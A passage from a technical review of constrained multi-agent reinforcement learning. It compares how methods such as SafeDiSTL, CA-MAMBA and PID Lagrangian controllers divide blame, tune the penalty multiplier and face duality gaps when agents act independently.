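SafeDiSTL's safety got much worse as the task became harder. Safe success fell to 16.2% with two obstacles and 3.5% with three, compared with 4.5% and 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL kept clear in only 17.4% of episodes, while the equal-blame versions with the same cost did so in 62% and 71%. Those teams hardly ever arrived, so their safety was of little use. But SafeDiSTL also kept clear slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which did so in 21.2% of episodes. One possible reason is that SafeDiSTL caps λ, so further violations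 can't strengthen the penalty once λ reaches the cap.

### Where equal blame did not cause caution

In the navigation task, four agents pass through two staggered gaps to a common destination. They must stay close enough together to keep a radio network connected for the whole episode. In the traffic task, six outer regions of a city each control how many vehicles enter a shared centre, whose occupancy must stay below a limit. Beyond a certain point, additional vehicles in the centre slow traffic for everyone.

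The navigation columns give percentages of episodes. The traffic columns are relative to MAPPO, so 0.5 means half as many completed trips or half as much time over the limit.

| Method | Arrived | Stayed connected | Both | Trips | Time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 | 0.425 | 0.009 |
| MACPO | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 | 0.476 | 0.000 |
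| Equal blame, running maximum | 54.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.786 | 0.005 |
| Equal blame, running maximum, Adam | 50.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Equal blame, cost per step | 12.6 | 90.4 | 12.0 | 0.388 | 0.000 |
| Equal blame, cost per step, Adam | 61.3 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 0.881 | 0.985 |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 | 0.714 | 0.003 |

In traffic, using equal blame with the running maximum resulted in 10% more trips than SafeDiSTL and almost as little time over the limit. Dividing the blame unequally therefore brought no benefit, perhaps because the six regions have similar roles and equal shares are about right.

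Zheng and colleagues report that SafeDiSTL carried 50% to 68% more trips than the standard methods, but most of this gain seems to come from how it counts cost. A version that split blame equally and used an ordinary cost per step carried 0.388 of the unconstrained trips, close to MAPPO-Lagrangian's 0.425. Switching that version to the running maximum doubled the first figure. Results for the version with a cost per step varied a lot between seeds, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

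In navigation, equal blame with the running maximum made the team too lax. The agents stayed connected in 2.6% of episodes, hardly more than with no constraint. With SafeDiSTL, they stayed connected in 54.7% and also reached the destination more often. So dividing the blame helped a great deal, but because it made a weak penalty effective, not because it made an overcautious team less cautious.

One equal-blame version, which used a cost per step and a fixed step size for λ, was too cautious in navigation. The team stayed connected in 90% of episodes but arrived in only 13%. When Zheng and colleagues changed only the optimiser for λ, the team stayed connected in 12% of episodes and arrived in 61%. A team under equal blame can therefore be paralysed or ignore the constraint, and which of these happens depends a lot on how λ is updated.

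### The centralised critic and its target

Patel and Truong list centralised critics among the features of the global penalties they object to. SafeDiSTL is useful for testing this objection because it has centralised critics for both reward and cost. The centralised cost critic learns to predict each portion of the cost before it is divided among the agents. Each agent's cost advantage comes from a local critic, which estimates that agent's share of future costs from its own observation. The centralised cost critic affects the policies only indirectly, through a term in the training loss that keeps the average of the local predictions close to the central one.

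The ablations kept this arrangement of critics but changed how the program divides and counts cost and how it updates λ. In one-obstacle transport, safe success was 0.2% or 5.6% with equal blame and 35.6% with divided blame. A centralised critic is therefore compatible with both low and high safe success. The difference came from the target, which is the cost each agent learns to avoid.

A centralised critic can even help to divide blame. COMA, a 2018 method that Zheng and colleagues discuss, uses one to compare an agent's action with its alternatives while holding its teammates' actions fixed, which requires the critic to have access to every agent's actions. COMA makes this comparison for reward, but it could also be made for cost.

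An undivided target isn't always harmful either. *DeCOM* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) keeps the cost averaged over the team but separates it from the reward. Each agent has a base policy that learns only to earn reward, and a second policy that adjusts the base action and learns only to reduce violations. Agents share their base actions with neighbours before acting.

DeCOM met all three cost limits in a treasure-collecting game with three unsafe regions. A Lagrangian baseline exceeded all three, with costs of 1.05, 1.47 and 2.38 against limits of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Its training did not stabilize, and it earned slightly less reward than DeCOM. However, DeCOM failed to meet at least one limit in each of the other three environments.

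### Finding the source of a risk without exact physics

SafeDiSTL can compute its shares only if the simulator supplies the derivatives of each new state with respect to each action. Zheng and colleagues obtained these by using simulators with smoothed contact forces. They acknowledge that such derivatives can be hard to get when there is a lot of contact. This is a drawback because the method's main example, robots pushing a package, depends on contact.

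The suggested alternative is finite differences, in which the program changes each action slightly and reruns the simulation. The transport task has three robots with two force components each, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps, so testing every component would take up to 3,000 extra runs per episode. The program could skip steps that add no cost. The extra runs are needed only during training, since the finished policies don't use the derivatives.

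*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) avoids the problem by learning a model of what will happen next. Its agents are automated cars that merge onto a motorway among human drivers. Each car has its own cost and limit, but this doesn't settle who is to blame when a car's cost rises, because another car may have created the risk. For example, a car that cuts in sharply can raise the cost of the car behind.

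For each action a car could take, CARGO's model generates eight possible five-step futures for that car and the others. The action's risk to a given car is the average cost of the two worst futures. CARGO then builds a reference policy by shifting the current policy towards less risky actions. A car's responsibility is how much riskier its actual action was than the reference. Unlike SafeDiSTL's shares, this measures avoidable harm, so a car that took the safest option for everyone bears no responsibility, however much influence it had.

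If a proposed policy update would use up too much of the cost limit, the cars that contribute more to the risk must reduce it by more. Teng and colleagues argue that requiring the same reduction from every car would overcorrect those with little responsibility and undercorrect the main sources of risk. They add that dividing responsibility is not enough, because the cars may be unable to make all the required reductions at once. CARGO therefore limits each reduction to half of what a small policy update could achieve, checks whether any policy can satisfy all the requirements, and relaxes them if none can.

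In dense traffic, with three random seeds, CARGO merged every car from the ramp without a crash in 31.0% of episodes, compared with 18.7% for the best baseline. Its crash rate was 56% lower than that of the baseline with the fewest crashes. But many dense-traffic episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge, so the low crash rate may partly reflect cars that never merged. The baselines didn't include MAPPO-Lagrangian, MACPO or SafeDiSTL, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from dividing the blame.

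### Costs that belong to pairs

Blame is simpler to keep local when a collision involves only two agents. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) gives every pair of agents its own reward and cost. All pairs share one network, which predicts the reward and the number of collisions that each combination of the two agents' actions will lead to. The agents then exchange messages to find a joint action with a high total score, defined as reward minus λ times collisions. The method does not use a centralised critic.

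During training, each agent has its own multiplier, which rises when that agent is in too many collisions. But the program averages the multipliers before the agents choose their actions, since the messages make sense only if every pair uses the same scale. In testing, the researchers set a single multiplier, λ, by hand. Collisions therefore carry the same weight for every agent, but a collision between two agents counts only in that pair's prediction.

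Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks without touching each other. With three agents and λ between 0 and 0.2, the teams covered 46% to 48% of the landmarks. These figures are from the paper's tables, which don't match the 70% to 82% given in its text. MAPPO-Lagrangian covered about 10%, with more collisions. The results are averages over only two random seeds, but the gap is large.

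The gap can't be due to better handling of cost, though. At λ = 0 the agents ignored predicted collisions when choosing their actions, but they still covered 48% of the landmarks and collided less than the MAPPO-Lagrangian team. This may be due to the messages or to the reward, which credits each agent with the coverage the team would lose without that agent.

Coverage fell to 17.5% at λ = 1 and to 1.3% at λ = 10, even though this team had no centralised critic and its collisions counted only against the pairs involved. A λ that is too large can stop a team from doing its task even when the penalty falls only on the agents that collide.

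With ten agents, the pairwise method's advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian is less clear than the paper claims. MAPPO-Lagrangian covered 12.6% of the landmarks with 0.025 colliding pairs per step, while the pairwise method at λ = 2 covered 12.2% with 0.034. The pairwise method could cover more at a lower λ, but only with more collisions. MAPPO-Lagrangian's two runs differed so widely that its average is not very informative.

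The pairwise method also depends on assumptions that the package example violates. Its theory requires each agent's movement to depend only on that agent's own actions, and the total cost to be a sum over pairs of agents. Both assumptions hold in the landmark task, where agents pass through each other when they collide. In the package example, the package's movement depends on what all three robots do together, and when it hits an obstacle, the cost can't be attributed to any one pair.

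## The view that the multiplier is set badly

One response to critics is that a penalty works well if its weight, λ, is right. If λ is too low, the team of agents exceeds its budget, and if it is too high, the team gives up return it could have earned safely. Changing λ can produce some of the failures that critics attribute to late penalties or misplaced blame. In Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' work, the agents almost stopped covering landmarks when λ was high. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, changing the optimiser for λ turned an overcautious team into a lax one.

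OmniSafe warns users that a large starting value or learning rate for λ may leave the agent with little reward, and that otherwise the agent may violate the constraint. In theory, a right value exists for a single agent. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, at the optimal λ, maximising reward minus λ times cost has the same solution as the constrained problem. But finding that value can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

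A multiplier that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded the largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in another two. The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but λ has to be ten times larger to produce it.

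### Why the usual update overshoots

The idea that the fault lies in how λ is updated goes back to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). They treat training as a control problem, in which λ is adjusted to keep the measured cost at a set point. The usual update adds up past cost overruns, which engineers call integral control.

λ is a running total of how far the cost has been above or below the budget, so it lags behind the cost. This lag can make training swing between overspending and excess caution. λ peaks just as the cost falls back to the budget, so the cost keeps falling. λ reaches its lowest point only when the cost has climbed back to the budget, so the cost overruns again.

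Stooke and colleagues take the mathematics from a 1988 paper by Platt and Barr. Write x for the policy's parameters, g for the overrun J_C − d, and η for the step size of λ. If training ran continuously instead of in steps, x would obey

x″ + A x′ + η g ∇g = 0

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget. The matrix A, which depends on the curvature of reward and cost, acts as friction. If there is too little friction, the policy swings back and forth.

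### The three terms of PID control

Stooke and colleagues replace the running total with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

- Δ is the current overrun, J_C − d, which is negative when the team is under budget.
- I is the running total of Δ, cut off at zero. With the other two terms removed, this is the usual multiplier.
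- ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen.

The three constants K, called gains, set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds to an overrun at once and turns negative as soon as the cost is under budget. In the spring equation, it adds K_P ∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can only increase the friction. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even when the cost is within budget.

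Suppose the budget is 25 and the gains are K_P = 0.02, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.03. The cost has been steady at 10 and then changes as shown in the table, with the same costs for both rules.

| Cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ from the running total alone | λ from all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 30 | +5 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 26 | +1 | 6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 20 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

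In the first row, the team is still under budget, but the full controller already applies a penalty because the cost has doubled. In the last row, the penalty disappears as soon as the team is back under budget.

The derivative term partly answers Patel and Truong's complaint that penalties react only after a violation. But it extrapolates the trend in cost over the course of training. It can't predict an agent's collision eight steps ahead, as Co2PO's hazard predictor is meant to. It is also sensitive to noise, since it subtracts one noisy measurement from another. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the costs and compare measurements 15 updates apart.

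The controller was tested on single robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the usual update, cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. A larger step size removed the oscillations but lowered the return. On a task with a 12-jointed walking robot, a step size of 0.1 made the penalty jump between its extremes from one update to the next. Adding the proportional term at a step size of 0.001 damped most of the oscillation and kept the return high, because the steadier penalty let the robot keep learning about reward.

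The jumps in λ follow from the mathematics of the Lagrangian. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, an update that solves for λ exactly sets it to either zero or the highest permitted value, even when cost is measured perfectly. Gradual changes in λ come from taking small steps, so the step size matters a great deal.

### Tuning the tuner

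PID control replaces one step size with three gains, and researchers disagree about whether this helps. Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term made the choice of the integral gain, K_I, less critical in all four environments they tested. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. In a driving task, both methods had a return of 2.91, with mean costs of 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for the plain update.

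A tight limit makes it especially easy to set the multiplier badly. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term, a running total, grows rapidly if training starts from an unsafe policy. The paper replaces the total with a bounded weighted average. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that a higher learning rate for λ could sharply degrade performance, and advises keeping it far below the policy's learning rate. Convergence proofs also assume that the multiplier changes slowly. But Stooke and colleagues note that a slow multiplier may allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

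Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID's gains rarely transfer well between tasks. Their controller estimates disturbances to the cost, such as a change in the policy, and corrects for them. It also starts with a target equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the budget, so that λ doesn't jump at the start. They report up to 74% fewer violations. They also derive a minimum safe value for one of the gains, but it depends on how sharply the disturbances can change, which a designer will rarely know in advance.

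### CA-MAMBA, a team that learns in a simulator of its own

All of these studies trained single agents. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) provides the most direct test with teams. Its method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator of the task, called a world model, and trains the policies mostly inside it. Episodes described below as "real" are played in the benchmark itself, which is also a computer program.

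1. Four parallel processes play real episodes with recent versions of the policies, and the program stores the results.
2. The world model learns from the stored episodes. It compresses each agent's history into a short summary, then learns to predict the agent's next summary, the team's reward and the agent's own cost. The summaries also draw on messages between the agents.
3. Starting from stored situations, the model generates 14 further steps under the current policies.
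4. Critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow those 14 steps. The program computes a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each simulated action and rescales both to the same spread.
5. The policies learn from the combined advantage A_R − λA_C, with the same kind of clipped update as in MAPPO-Lagrangian.
6. After each real episode, the program raises or lowers the team's single λ (β in the paper) according to the real cost of that episode.

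Because of the rescaling in step 4, λ = 1 gives cost and reward equal weight, whatever their units. Most of the learning happens without interacting with the benchmark, so CA-MAMBA uses far fewer real steps than the standard methods.

### The gap between simulated and real cost

The policies learn only from simulated cost, but the budget applies to real cost. Suppose the same policies run for 14 steps from the same situation, once in the benchmark and once in the model. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the difference in expected discounted cost is

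J_real − J_simulated = Σ γᵗ (B_c(t) + γ B_V(t)),  for t = 0 to 13

B_c(t) is the average amount by which the model underestimates the cost of step t. B_V(t) is the average amount by which it underestimates the cost of the remaining steps because it mispredicts where the team will go next. Both averages cover the situations the team actually visits, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

A designer could tighten the budget by a margin that bounds these errors, but in practice the margin is too large to be useful. It depends on the model's error in predicting the next situation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and any error above 0.16 makes the margin larger than the largest possible gap. The estimates from training were around 0.7. They overstate the error, because even a perfect model couldn't predict everything in the next observation, but a designer can't use them to justify a smaller margin.

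Shmueli and Shperberg therefore measured the gap between predicted and real cost directly. The model under-predicted cost in 17 of 18 runs, and the real cost in the remaining run was close to zero. Three of the runs were on a StarCraft battle and 15 on the two-agent half-cheetah. With the learned λ, the model under-predicted the real cost by 33% in the StarCraft battle and by 35% on the half-cheetah with a budget of 25. The half-cheetah figure is rough because the three runs behind it gave 68%, 23% and 4%.

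In the StarCraft battle, the predictor of each step's cost was off by less than 1%, and the model's errors in predicting the next situation were in the same direction as the gap. But the logged estimates of B_c and B_V together imply a gap more than twice as large as the measured one on StarCraft and only a tenth as large on the half-cheetah. One reason is that they use the critic's estimate of all future cost instead of the cost within the 14 steps.

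The multiplier λ follows real cost, so it can settle only where the real constraint holds. If it followed simulated cost, it would stop rising while the team was still over its real budget. It also doesn't matter if the model underestimates every cost by the same proportion, because the rescaling in step 4 removes the difference.

But real cost sets only the strength of the penalty, and the model's predictions still determine which actions receive it. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with two actions. The safe one has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the model has never recorded the unsafe event, it predicts zero cost for both. The policy then chooses the unsafe action every time, and λ rises forever without any effect. Because λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero, a better way of setting it would not help.

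### Six ways to set λ in one battle

The battle takes place on a StarCraft map called 8m, where eight agents each control one soldier against eight enemies. The cost is the number of soldiers lost. If the episode ends with enemies still alive, the surviving soldiers normally count toward the cost as well. Shmueli and Shperberg set the budget to zero and trained the team for 100,000 real steps under six rules for λ. The table gives averages over three runs.

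| How λ is set | Cost | Win rate | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Learned from simulated cost | 2.49 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Learned from real cost | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0 | 5 |
| PID on real cost | 8.00 | 0 | 8.28 |

The three middle rules are too close to rank, since their costs varied by 0.2 to 0.4 between runs. They differ much more from the other rules. A weight of 1 cut the cost by two thirds and raised the win rate by half, but the agents lost every battle with a weight of 5.

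The penalty on this map is fully shared, since every agent receives it for every loss. It worked very well at one weight and failed completely at another, so sharing the penalty doesn't by itself make a team of eight fail. Zheng and colleagues' argument about blame may still hold for other tasks.

The learned λ was designed to change slowly. Each real episode changes it by 0.00004 times the overrun, so a battle in which all eight soldiers die raises it by 0.00032. λ would need about 3,100 such battles to reach 1, and the whole experiment lasted roughly 3,000.

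The effect is clearer with a budget of 4. With the learned λ, the team ended with a cost of 5.03 and a win rate of 0.69, both worse than with a budget of zero. λ rises only when the cost exceeds the budget, so the looser budget made it rise even more slowly. The team exceeded the budget of 4, although the same learner reached a cost of 1.75 with λ fixed at 1. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that the multiplier was at fault and that the team could have met the constraint.

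### How excess caution led to the maximum cost

With λ at 5, the soldiers learned to avoid combat until time ran out. The cost could be 8 even if no soldier died, because the enemies were alive at the end and every survivor counted toward the cost. PID failed in the same way. Its proportional gain was 1, a value chosen for robot tasks, so an episode with a cost of 8 added 8 to λ at once, and λ passed 8 within 600 steps. Spoor and colleagues used a much smaller proportional gain, 0.0001, in their single-agent experiments.

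A controller depends on a stronger penalty lowering the cost. In this battle, a stronger penalty stops lowering the cost once the soldiers are hiding. The cost then stays at 8, so the controller keeps the penalty high, which keeps them hiding. PID's ability to relax the penalty quickly doesn't help because the cost never falls.

A team that wins while losing two soldiers has more reward and less cost than a team that hides, so winning is better at every value of λ. The hiding team had failed to find this better policy, rather than giving up reward for extra safety.

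The timing of the costs probably explains why. An untrained team that fights loses its soldiers within a short battle, while a team that hides incurs a cost only when time runs out, and discounting shrinks distant costs. The critic also seems to have missed most of the cost. In another set of runs with λ fixed at 5, its average estimate of future cost was 0.13. Discounting alone would reduce a cost of 8 to that level only if it were about 400 steps away, but battles on this map average around 33 steps.

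So a penalty that was too heavy too early stopped the team from fighting often enough to learn to win. Patel and Truong describe this suppressed exploration, and here the weight alone was enough to cause it. A weight of 5 might do no harm to a team that can already win, but none of the six rules covers that case.

### The half-cheetah, where speed has a price

The StarCraft battle is an odd test of caution because keeping soldiers alive also helps to win. On the half-cheetah, reward and cost conflict because both rise with speed. Shmueli and Shperberg trained the two-agent version for one million real steps with budgets of 5 and 25. The table again shows averages over three runs.

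| How λ is set | Return, d = 5 | Cost, d = 5 | Return, d = 25 | Cost, d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, usual step | 1,974 | 18.2 | 2,527 | 16.6 |
| Learned, ten times the step | 1,481 | 4.6 | 1,149 | 0.0 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 2,266 | 4.0 | 2,605 | 19.1 |
| PID | 2,077 | 6.1 | 1,555 | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1, first set | 1,954 | 0.6 | 2,282 | 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1, second set | 1,985 | 2.4 | 1,905 | 1.2 |
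| Fixed at 0 | 2,683 | 474 | 2,550 | 400 |

With a budget of 25, the usual step size for the multiplier kept the cost at 16.6. A step ten times larger brought the cost to zero but cut the return by 55%. The team trained with the larger step was over-conservative in the strict sense, because the other team earned a higher return while staying within budget. A larger step alone can therefore cause the over-conservatism that critics attribute to penalties in general.

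With a budget of 5, the team far exceeded the limit under the usual step and met it, at 4.6, under the larger step, which reduced the return by 25%. But with the larger step the team was within the limit only at the end of training, not at the two preceding checkpoints, and a weight fixed at 1 met the same limit without that loss. Starting the learned λ at 1 also gave higher returns than the larger step at both budgets, although one of the three runs exceeded the limit at each budget. The usual step may therefore have failed more because λ started close to zero than because λ changed too slowly.

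The 55% loss is also specific to this robot. With a budget of 25, the larger step reduced the return by 15% on the two-agent ant and by 4% on the four-agent ant, both well within the variation between runs. On the four-agent ant, the cost never reached the budget under the usual step, so λ stayed at zero. Under much tighter budgets, no learned or PID rule brought either ant within its limit.

### How much three runs can show

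The rows with λ fixed at 1 show how far the averages vary by chance. When λ is fixed, the budget does not affect training, so all four results come from identical settings. Their returns still range from 1,905 to 2,282, a difference of about a fifth. A gap of 10% or 20% between two rules on this task therefore means little. The 25% loss at the tight budget is borderline, and it would have been 10% with an earlier pair of runs. The 55% loss and the total failure at high weights on 8m are too large to dismiss as chance.

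The experiments show that a good weight exists for a particular team and that a bad one is enough to ruin it. This is a real objection to blaming the penalty itself for every cautious team. But because each benchmark has only one task, the experiments can't establish that a weight of 1 is right in general. Shmueli and Shperberg did not try that weight on the ants, and it suits their learner partly because the advantages are rescaled, so it wouldn't carry over to a method without rescaling.

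Spoor and colleagues provide broader evidence, though only for single agents. They trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, with ten seeds each, to map the best return available at each level of cost. They then compared a well-chosen fixed weight with the plain update and with PID without its derivative term. None of the three was consistently best, even on a single task. The table shows a task in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals while avoiding hazards.

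| How λ is set | Return, d = 10 | Cost, d = 10 | Return, d = 25 | Cost, d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen from the sweep | 5.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Plain update | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| PID | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |

At the tighter limit, PID's return was far higher than those of the other two rules, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. The other two stayed within the limit, and their returns were about 70% to 75% lower than at the looser one. Most of this loss seems to come from the limit itself rather than from excessive caution, since a weight chosen by hand after a search did no better than the plain update.

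## The view that no single penalty can steer agents who act independently

Better tuning can help only if a right value of λ exists. Under mild conditions one exists for a single agent, but it may not for a team whose members draw their actions independently. At every λ, the team policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost may either exceed the budget or earn far less reward than the budget allows.

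### When a price can replace a limit

Let P* be the best return of any policy within the budget. For a given λ, the most that a learner can get from the penalised objective is

D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d) ]

D(λ) is never below P*, because the best feasible policy has a cost of at most d and so scores at least P* on the penalised objective. The dual value, D*, is the lowest value of D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0. The difference D* − P* is the duality gap, and strong duality means this gap is zero. In that case, the best feasible policy maximises the penalised objective at the λ that gives D*. If the gap is positive and the best feasible policy uses its whole budget, that policy does not maximise the penalised objective at any λ.

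Even under strong duality, a policy that maximises the penalised objective at the optimal λ may violate the constraints, because several policies can tie for the maximum. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to keep visiting two areas. At the optimal multipliers, visiting both areas scores the same as staying in one of them forever, so a learner can maximise the penalised objective exactly and still leave an area unattended.

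### Why one agent has no gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove strong duality for a single agent in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy strictly satisfies the constraints (Slater's condition).

1. Each policy has an occupation measure, which records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.
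2. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this measure. If a measure is the average of two others, its return and cost are the averages of theirs.
3. The measures form a convex set, so for any two policies there is a third whose measure is their average.
4. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget. If a budget of 20 allows a return of 10 and a budget of 40 allows 16, a budget of 30 must allow at least 13.
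5. A concave curve has a straight line through each point that never dips below the curve. The slope of the line at the actual budget is the right λ.

Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but this adds little to the gap. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the occupation measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 25ε at a discount factor of 0.96.

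The result also covers a team in which one central controller picks the joint action, since the controller is in effect a single agent. The third step fails when the agents act independently.

### Two agents who go or stay

An invented game makes the failure easy to see. Two robots each decide once whether to go into a corridor or stay out. If both go, they can move a load, and the team earns a reward of 1. If at least one goes, the corridor is closed to people, and the team incurs a cost of 1. The budget is 0.5. If the robots go with probabilities p and q, then

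J_R = pq  and  J_C = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

The robots stay within the budget only if (1 − p)(1 − q) is at least 0.5. Under this constraint, the reward is highest at p = q = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293, where it is only 0.086. If the robots could see the same coin toss, they could both go on heads and stay on tails, which would give a reward of 0.5 at the same cost. Without the coin, one robot goes alone in 41% of episodes, and these episodes use most of the budget.

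| Budget | Best p = q | Reward, independent draws | Reward, shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rewards for independent draws are not concave in the budget, since half of the largest budget yields less than a tenth of the largest reward. The single-agent proof therefore fails at its fourth step.

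The penalised objective is

L = pq − λ(p + q − pq − 0.5) = (1 + λ)pq − λ(p + q) + λ/2

For a fixed λ, L is linear in p and in q separately, so its maximum is at a corner, where neither robot randomises. L is 1 − λ/2 if both always go, λ/2 if neither goes, and −λ/2 if only one goes. Below λ = 1, L is highest when both always go, which has a cost of 1 and exceeds the budget. Above λ = 1, L is highest when neither goes, which uses none of the budget and earns no reward. At λ = 1 the two choices tie at 0.5, which is the dual value. The duality gap is 0.5 − 0.086 ≈ 0.414, and no λ makes p = q ≈ 0.293 maximise L.

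Independent draws lower the best reward the robots can earn within the budget from 0.5 to 0.086, and no training method can change that limit. Separately, a fixed penalty can't keep them even at 0.086.

### What gradient learning does in this game

Learning algorithms take small steps instead of jumping to the maximum, so they might be expected to settle somewhere in between. The slope of L in p is

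(1 + λ)q − λ = q − λ(1 − q)

A robot that goes more often earns more reward only when its partner also goes. It adds cost only when its partner stays, because a partner that goes has already closed the corridor. Going more often therefore benefits the robot only if its partner goes with a probability q > λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | Penalised optimum | Partner must go with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | both go | 0.167 |
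| 0.414 | both go | 0.293 |
| 1 | tie | 0.5 |
| 4 | nobody goes | 0.8 |
| 99 | nobody goes | 0.99 |

At λ ≈ 0.414, the threshold equals 0.293, the probability in the best independent policy. Both slopes are then zero, but the policy is a saddle point, not a peak. If both robots raise their probabilities by a small ε, or both lower them by ε, L increases by about 1.41ε². L falls only if one robot goes more often and the other less. Once chance moves both probabilities in the same direction, the gradient pushes them further that way, and learning leaves the constrained optimum.

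Suppose both robots drift up to going 99% of the time. The team is far over its budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the robots would be better off if both stayed, but neither gains by holding back alone until λ passes 99. After they stop, if each still goes 1% of the time by chance, neither gains by going more often until λ falls below about 0.01. The team can therefore spend a long time over budget and then a long time doing almost nothing, which can look like both of the failures that critics describe.

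A λ that reacts quickly enough can prevent this. With Stooke and colleagues' PID controller and small training steps, a proportional gain above √2 ≈ 1.41 makes the joint drift shrink, and the robots return to 0.293. This works because λ changes with every small change in the team's behaviour. Neither a fixed weight nor the usual running total can make the drift shrink.

Enforcing the limit at each update also avoids the drift, but the result may be poor. Suppose each robot in turn maximises the reward within the budget while its partner's probability stays fixed, as an idealised version of MACPO would. From p = q = 0.1, the first robot can raise its probability to 0.444, which uses up the budget. The second then can't go more often, so the team's reward stays at 0.044, about half the best. Smaller changes on each turn would share the budget more evenly.

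If a robot's partner always goes, the robot cannot keep the team within the budget. Some theoretical results assume this cannot happen. One proof that a constrained equilibrium exists requires every agent to be able to restore safety whatever the others do, according to *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025), which studies agents with their own constraints. The paper calls this requirement often unrealistic, because in traffic it would mean that each vehicle could guarantee on its own that it won't collide.

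### Where the single-agent proof breaks

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that teams can have a positive duality gap. They write the team's problem in terms of the occupation measure, as in the single-agent proof, and add the requirement that the agents draw their actions independently. In each state, the probability of a joint action must equal the probability of one agent's action times the probability of the others' actions. This equation is quadratic in the measure, and its solutions do not form a convex set. In the go-or-stay game, "both always go" and "nobody ever goes" each satisfy it, but their average does not.

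The extra equations also make the problem harder to solve. With one agent, the constrained problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. A team without constraints always has an optimal policy in which no agent randomises, and standard methods find it. Chen and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for a team with constraints.

Their proof also shows that the duality gap is exactly the return the team loses because its members can't coordinate their random choices. Once λ is fixed, the penalised problem has no constraint, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Independent agents can carry out that policy as well as a central controller could, because it involves no random choices to coordinate. The dual value is therefore the same for both. By the single-agent theorem, that value is the best return a central controller can achieve within the budget, so the gap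 is the difference between that return and the best that independent agents can achieve within the same budget.

Chen and colleagues point out that two earlier convergence proofs show only that training reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which could be a saddle like the one at 0.293. In their own analysis of the Lagrangian method, the bound on constraint violations includes a term equal to twice the duality gap, which does not shrink with longer training.

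### An algorithm without multipliers

To avoid the gap, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that never adds reward and cost together. Their constraints set minimum safety scores instead of maximum costs. One iteration runs as follows.

1. The program checks the safety scores in random order and stops at the first that misses its minimum by more than a set tolerance.
2. If it finds one, that score becomes the target for this iteration. Otherwise the reward is the target.
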